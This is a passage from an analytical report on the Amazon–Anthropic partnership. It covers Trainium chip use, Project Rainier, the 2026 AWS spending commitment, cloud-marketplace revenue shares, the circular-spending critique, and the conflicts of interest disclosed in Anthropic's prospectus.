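By November 2024, Amazon's executives were giving chips more prominence. In CRN's *AWS, Amazon CEOs On ‘Remarkable’ New $4 Billion Anthropic Investment And Partnership*, Jassy emphasised AWS's new role in training and said Anthropic was excited about Trainium's "price-performance advantage". Garman still began with Bedrock customers' response, so the executives had changed their emphasis more than their reasons.

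About two weeks earlier, The Information had published a less flattering account. Amazon was asking Anthropic to use a large number of servers with Amazon's chips, while Anthropic preferred servers with Nvidia's, according to a person involved in the discussions. The same report said the size of the investment could depend on how many Amazon chips Anthropic agreed to use, according to PYMNTS's *Report Says Amazon May Be Negotiating New Anthropic Investment*. Verdict noted that neither company had commented.

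This press report relies on one unnamed source, and the companies did not announce any such condition. The November terms fit the report well, since Anthropic made AWS its primary training partner and got another $4 billion. They would also fit if Anthropic's engineers simply preferred Trainium2, the version AWS launched that December. But if Amazon did make using its chips a condition, Anthropic's use of them was an even weaker endorsement than Jassy suggested.

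### Jassy's later explanations

Jassy has since talked about chips mainly in terms of cost. On the February 2025 earnings call, he said Amazon had built its own AI chips because customers wanted better performance for their money, according to CRN's *AWS Optimistic About Growth Despite Supply Chain, Power Constraints*. In his shareholder letter two months later, he called chips "the biggest culprit" for the high cost of AI and pointed out that most AI depended on one chip supplier.

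In the April 2026 letter, Jassy was more open about the benefit to Amazon itself. He expected Trainium, at scale, to save the company tens of billions of dollars a year in capital spending and to give AWS an operating margin several percentage points higher than if it relied on other companies' chips for inference, according to Amazon. In October 2026, Jassy said Amazon intended to offer Trainium outside AWS in late 2027, as 鲍 reported in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*.

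Jassy continued to make the choice argument in 2025. On the February call, he predicted that virtually all big generative AI applications would use several types of model, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Pledges $26B Quarterly for GenAI and Retail Overhaul*. *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports a more specific forecast from October 2026, when Jassy said that six to eight models could handle at least 95% of workloads within two to three years, and that most customers would use more than one. This would suit Amazon, because a developer with several close competitors, including Anthropic, would have less power to dictate terms to AWS.

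### OpenAI as a test of the choice argument

By April 2026, Amazon had also invested $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI had committed to spend over $100 billion with AWS. Digital Today reported that Garman saw no problem in backing both developers and called it "the way AWS has done business for a long time". He gave the example of Oracle, which competes with AWS but sells its database products on AWS.

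Amazon later put more than six times its original $8 billion into Anthropic's closest rival, which fits the customer-choice argument well. It would have had little reason to do so if it had mainly wanted to promote Claude.

It fits the catching-up interpretation equally well. Garman justified the investment by arguing that AWS needed access to OpenAI's models to compete, because Microsoft's cloud already offered both developers' models (Shopifreaks, *AWS CEO says investing billions in both Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). Selipsky had avoided this kind of reasoning in 2023. AWS was also trying to win back an old customer. *How Amazon got OpenAI back* (Heath, 2026) reports that court documents showed Amazon had been OpenAI's first cloud partner.

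It is less clear how many customers were waiting for OpenAI's models. For *OpenAI’s AWS Push Comes As Customers Embrace Rivals*, Perloff spoke to six firms that used AWS or advised its customers. They said they and their clients were happy with the models already on Bedrock, including Claude and Nova, though some might evaluate OpenAI's offering. The sample is small, but the answers suggest that Claude had filled much of the gap AWS had in 2023.

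## What chip use, cloud spending and Claude sales show

By late 2026, Anthropic was running Claude on more than a million of Amazon's chips, had committed to spending at least $110 billion on AWS and had over 100,000 customers on Bedrock. This is broadly what Amazon's executives had predicted. But the same evidence makes it doubtful that AWS is still Anthropic's largest supplier, and raises the question of how much of this business Amazon itself funded.

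### What the joint chip work involves

Most of the arithmetic in training a model like Claude is multiplying large tables of numbers. A chip does this quickly only if the numbers reach its arithmetic units in time, and general-purpose software often leaves those units idle. Anthropic's engineers write kernels for Trainium that control how the chip divides up each calculation and when it fetches data. Anthropic also contributes to Neuron, AWS's software for the chips, which could help other developers who use it.

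Anthropic also influences the design of Amazon's chips. In April 2026, Amazon wrote that its chip designers and Anthropic's engineers were in touch almost daily, on everything from low-level optimisation to the architecture of future chips. AWS can't alter a chip it has already made, so what it learns from training Claude on one generation mostly benefits the next.

This is close to what Selipsky hoped for in 2023. But the evidence comes from the two partners, and their accounts do not measure how much faster or cheaper Trainium became because of Anthropic.

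### Project Rainier

The largest result of the chip partnership is Project Rainier, a cluster of Trainium2 chips that AWS built for Anthropic. AWS announced it in December 2024, according to Data Centre Magazine's *AWS*, and put it into use on 29 October 2025 with nearly 500,000 chips. In 2023, AWS had advertised clusters of up to 30,000 first-generation Trainium chips. PPC Land reported that Rainier offered more than five times the computing power Anthropic had used to train its earlier models.

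Much of the coverage mixed what was working with what AWS planned to add.

| Date | Working | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Nothing yet | The cluster itself |
| October 2025 | Nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips; seven buildings in Indiana | Over one million chips for Anthropic by the end of 2025; about 30 buildings drawing up to 2.2 gigawatts |
| April 2026 | Over one million Trainium2 chips in use by Anthropic | Nearly 1 gigawatt of Trainium2 and Trainium3 capacity by the end of 2026; up to 5 gigawatts in all |

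The figures for buildings and power come from Converge Digest's *AWS Activates Project Rainier Data Center Campus*, which describes an $11 billion site in New Carlisle, Indiana. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that all of the nearly 500,000 chips were there, while Reuters described a cluster spread across several American data centres.

Anthropic said in April 2026 that it was using over one million Trainium2 chips "to train and serve Claude", so it had reached the target by then, though perhaps not by the end of 2025. That month, Amazon still described Rainier as having nearly half a million chips. Unless Amazon was repeating the launch figure, about half of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips were outside Rainier.

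Anthropic uses Rainier for training and inference, but neither company has said how many chips go to each. Rainier's scale shows that Anthropic uses Trainium for more than experiments, which the 2023 announcements had left in doubt. It does not show that Trainium is better than the alternatives, since a company short of computing capacity will buy whatever chips it can get. Anthropic was also buying Google's TPUs when Rainier opened, according to Constellation Research's *AWS fires up Project Rainier, Trainium2 cluster for Anthropic* (2025).

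Amazon said in April 2026 that Bedrock ran most of its inference on Trainium. This supports the argument that Bedrock customers could benefit from Amazon's chips without programming them. Amazon also reported more than 100,000 Trainium customers, but many of them probably use the chips only through Bedrock. The total is therefore weak evidence that other AI developers followed Anthropic's example, as Jassy had hoped.

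### The April 2026 agreement

In April 2026, Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on AWS technologies over ten years. In return, it secured up to 5 gigawatts of capacity for training and running Claude. Data centre companies measure capacity by electrical power because power often limits how many chips they can run. Five gigawatts is more than twice the planned capacity of the Indiana site.

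The commitment covers Trainium2, Trainium3 and Trainium4, along with Graviton, Amazon's general-purpose processor. Anthropic has the option to buy later generations of Amazon's chips. The companies agreed to expand inference in Asia and Europe and to offer Anthropic's full developer platform through AWS accounts.

Anthropic acknowledged in the announcement that rapid growth had strained its infrastructure and affected reliability for users, especially at peak hours. It expected "meaningful compute" from AWS within three months.

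Amazon invested $5 billion at once and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, "tied to certain commercial milestones". Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) reported that the deal valued Anthropic at $350 billion, less than the $380 billion valuation at which other investors had bought in two months earlier. Investors had since offered to invest at a valuation of more than $800 billion. Anthropic may have accepted the lower price partly because Amazon was also supplying computing power, though neither company said so.

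By the end of June, Amazon had paid $5 billion of the additional $20 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option*, 2026). The other $15 billion becomes available in $5 billion steps as Anthropic meets milestones for computing capacity under its commercial agreements with Amazon (Zinner, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, 2026). This directly ties the financing to the growth of the companies' cloud business, a link that did not appear in the 2023 and 2024 announcements.

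### What "primary" still means

Both companies said in April 2026 that Anthropic continued to choose AWS as its "primary training and cloud provider for mission-critical workloads". Yet Anthropic's later filings show a larger minimum commitment to Google than to Amazon, over a shorter period.

| Supplier | Minimum spending | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11 billion |
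| Google | About $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
| Microsoft | At least $47.2 billion | Until June 2033 | About $7 billion, if counted from mid-2026 |

These are purchase commitments, so Anthropic owes the money however much capacity it uses. If it spends less than the minimum with Amazon or Google, it must pay the difference, with some exceptions. Zinner adds that Anthropic can end any of the three agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach. However, Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver capacity, according to Sean (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

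Anthropic could spend far more with Amazon than the average minimum of $11 billion a year. But other suppliers have grown very quickly. Anthropic has agreed to rent Nvidia-based computing from SpaceXAI, a subsidiary of Elon Musk's SpaceX, for up to $120.5 billion. Anthropic expected all of this capacity to be available in December 2026, when the bill would reach about $3.1 billion a month, more than three times the average monthly minimum for Amazon. Either side can cancel from early 2027 with 90 days' notice.

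Spending in the third quarter of 2026 also suggests that AWS did not supply most of Anthropic's computing. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that compute costs were 58% of revenue, or about $9.8 billion. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributes $5.0 billion of its costs to computing under short-term commitments. Unless AWS supplied much of that too, it received well under half of what Anthropic spent on computing. Short-term computing costs significantly more, so AWS may have supplied a larger share of the computing than its share of the spending suggests.

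Anthropic's 2023 plan to run a majority of its workloads on AWS has therefore probably lapsed, at least by spending. The label "primary" now describes AWS's status as a partner more than its share of Anthropic's spending. Anthropic may still do most of its training, or its most critical work, on AWS, which would justify the label, but the companies have published nothing that would let outsiders check this.

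### Claude on Bedrock and in Amazon's products

Claude has been available on Bedrock since April 2023. Anthropic counted tens of thousands of Claude customers there in November 2024, and the number had grown to over 100,000 by April 2026. Amazon called Claude one of the most popular model families on Bedrock, which suggests that the demand Selipsky described was real.

Amazon also said that Lyft's customer service assistant, which uses Claude, had cut the average time to resolve a problem by 87%, and that a document search tool saved Pfizer's scientists 16,000 hours a year. Amazon chose these examples and did not explain how the customers had measured the savings. Customer numbers are also a limited measure, because a company that tests Claude once may count the same as one that spends millions.

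Amazon also uses Claude in its own products. In April 2026, it named Amazon Connect (customer service software), Kiro (a programming tool) and Amazon Quick (a workplace assistant). Claude also works alongside Amazon's own models in Alexa+, the version of the Alexa voice assistant that Amazon launched in 2025. Executives said little about this use when they justified the investment, so it has turned out to be more important than their statements suggested. Neither company has said how much Amazon pays to use Claude in these products.

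### How much revenue comes through the clouds

Many businesses buy Claude through an existing cloud account, and the cloud company collects the payment and keeps a fee. These sales have grown much faster than Anthropic's direct sales over the whole period.

| Period | Share of Anthropic's revenue from cloud marketplaces |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 11% |
| 2024 | 32% |
| 2025 | 47% |
| First half of 2026 | 48% |
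| First nine months of 2026 | About 44% |

The marketplace share of Anthropic's revenue fell to about 40% in the third quarter of 2026. Applying the percentages to its revenue gives marketplace sales of about $7.8 billion in the first half and $14.6 billion over nine months, or about $6.8 billion in the third quarter.

The 2026 percentages cover Amazon, Google and Microsoft together, and the 2025 percentage covers Amazon and Google, according to 龙's *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese-language summary of a Reuters report on the draft prospectus. Because the figures don't separate out Bedrock or AWS, Amazon can't be credited with the full 44% of Anthropic's sales, and the growth could have come mostly from one rival cloud.

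Still, the clouds gave Anthropic a quick route to large organisations, as Amodei said they would. Claude did not become exclusive to AWS, and in its April 2026 announcement with Amazon, Anthropic advertised it as the only frontier model available on all three of the largest clouds.

### The circular-spending objection

Critics of deals like this one argue that the money goes in a circle. Amazon invests in Anthropic, Anthropic spends the money on AWS computing, and Amazon reports that spending as cloud revenue. The growth in Amazon's cloud business then looks like customer demand, though Amazon has in effect paid for part of it. Investors may then value both companies more highly, which also raises the value of Amazon's stake.

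Following one dollar through the accounts shows what is right about this.

| Step | Anthropic's accounts | Amazon's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon invests $1 | $1 of cash, matched by a debt or new shares; no revenue | $1 of cash becomes a $1 investment; no expense |
| Anthropic spends it on AWS | $1 of cost | $1 of revenue, minus the cost of providing the computing |
| A business buys $1 of Claude through AWS | $1 of revenue and about 16 cents of marketing cost | About 16 cents in fees |

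After the second step, Amazon has its dollar back, minus the cost of running the machines. It has also recorded a dollar of revenue and still owns its investment, although no outside customer has paid anything. This is legal, and Anthropic receives real computing power, but the revenue is not evidence that anyone outside the partnership wants the product.

In the third step, the money comes from an outside customer. Anthropic records the full dollar as revenue because it considers itself the main seller, and it counts the cloud provider's fee as a sales and marketing cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Anthropic can then spend part of the remaining 84 cents on AWS, which gives Amazon more cloud revenue.

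The 16 cents is Reuters' estimate for 2025, when fees to Amazon and Google came to about $351 million. Lichtenberg cites a Bloomberg report that fees to these partners increased by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, which would be at least 34 cents for each dollar of marketplace sales. Either the cloud providers now take a much larger cut or the two figures cover different fees.

OpenAI has told investors that Anthropic's method inflates its revenue by billions of dollars, according to the same Reuters reporting. Anthropic replied that it follows established accounting rules. The dispute matters more for comparing Anthropic with OpenAI than for the circular-spending objection, since customers paid the same amount whichever accounting method is used.

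### How far outside revenue answers it

The objection was strong in the partnership's early years. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure, so investors must have paid for much of that spending. But Amazon was only one source of money. It paid Anthropic $2.7 billion in 2025, equal to about a third of Anthropic's operating loss of more than $8 billion that year.

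By 2026, customers were paying Anthropic far more. Its revenue in the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, about twice Amazon's original $8 billion investment. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that its compute bill was $8.9 billion, less than a third of which went on serving customers. Some of the revenue came from Amazon's own use of Claude, but unless Amazon's spending was enormous, other customers were still paying far more than before.

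Anthropic's commitment to AWS is also too large for Amazon's investments alone to fund. The minimum Anthropic has promised to spend is almost 14 times the $8 billion, and about six times everything Amazon had invested by the end of 2026. If Amazon also pays the remaining $15 billion, its investments will total $33 billion, or 30% of that minimum. Anthropic must get the rest from customers or other investors. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that the average yearly minimum equals about 1.5% of Amazon's total revenue, although it would be a larger share of AWS's revenue.

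The remaining worry, narrower but more serious, is that demand could fall. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that businesses paying by use brought in about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and that many contracts let customers leave with little or no notice. In June 2026, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than a tenth of what it has promised Amazon alone. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that it must expand revenue "rapidly" to meet its commitments.

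Amazon shares this risk. If businesses bought less of Claude than expected, Amazon could lose marketplace fees and cloud revenue while its stake fell in value. A $110 billion contract gives Amazon a legal claim, but that claim would be worth much less if Anthropic couldn't pay. The main weakness of the arrangement is that so much of Amazon's gain, which appears in several places in its accounts, depends on one company's customers.

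### The conflicts Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic has warned investors that the cloud companies might put the computing needs of its rivals first, including "competitors in which they have invested". Amazon could do this for OpenAI, in which it has invested $50 billion.

Selling Claude through cloud providers gives them "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms", according to Anthropic's prospectus. Amazon could use this knowledge when it sets prices for its Nova models. At the end of 2025, Amazon and Google were also collecting 60% of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic, so a dispute with either could delay payments, even from customers that had contracts directly with Anthropic.

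The convertible notes also connect these roles. Zinner found that if any mature without converting, Amazon can recover the debt by withholding money it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements. This would matter only if Anthropic's value collapsed, which is when it would most need the cash.

Amazon's stake also gives it a strong reason not to damage Anthropic. At the end of September 2026, Amazon valued its holding at $238.7 billion, more than twice the minimum AWS spending it will receive over ten years. Denying Anthropic the computing power it needs in order to help Nova would risk that value. The stake probably protects Anthropic better from open hostility than from smaller disadvantages, such as slower chip deliveries or less help from AWS's sales staff.

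Anthropic has tried to reduce its dependence on all three clouds. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, describes software that assigns its work to Trainium, TPUs and chips from Nvidia and AMD across different suppliers. A newer programme, Anthropic Direct, goes further by leasing equipment in data centres that outside partners build and manage for Anthropic. The chipmaker Broadcom is leasing it equipment for about $125.2 billion over five years. Broadcom has also offered to finance the rent and, according to Cape Fear Advisors, bought $1 billion of Anthropic's shares at the listing. Anthropic is therefore reducing its reliance on Amazon partly by taking on another supplier that is also an investor.
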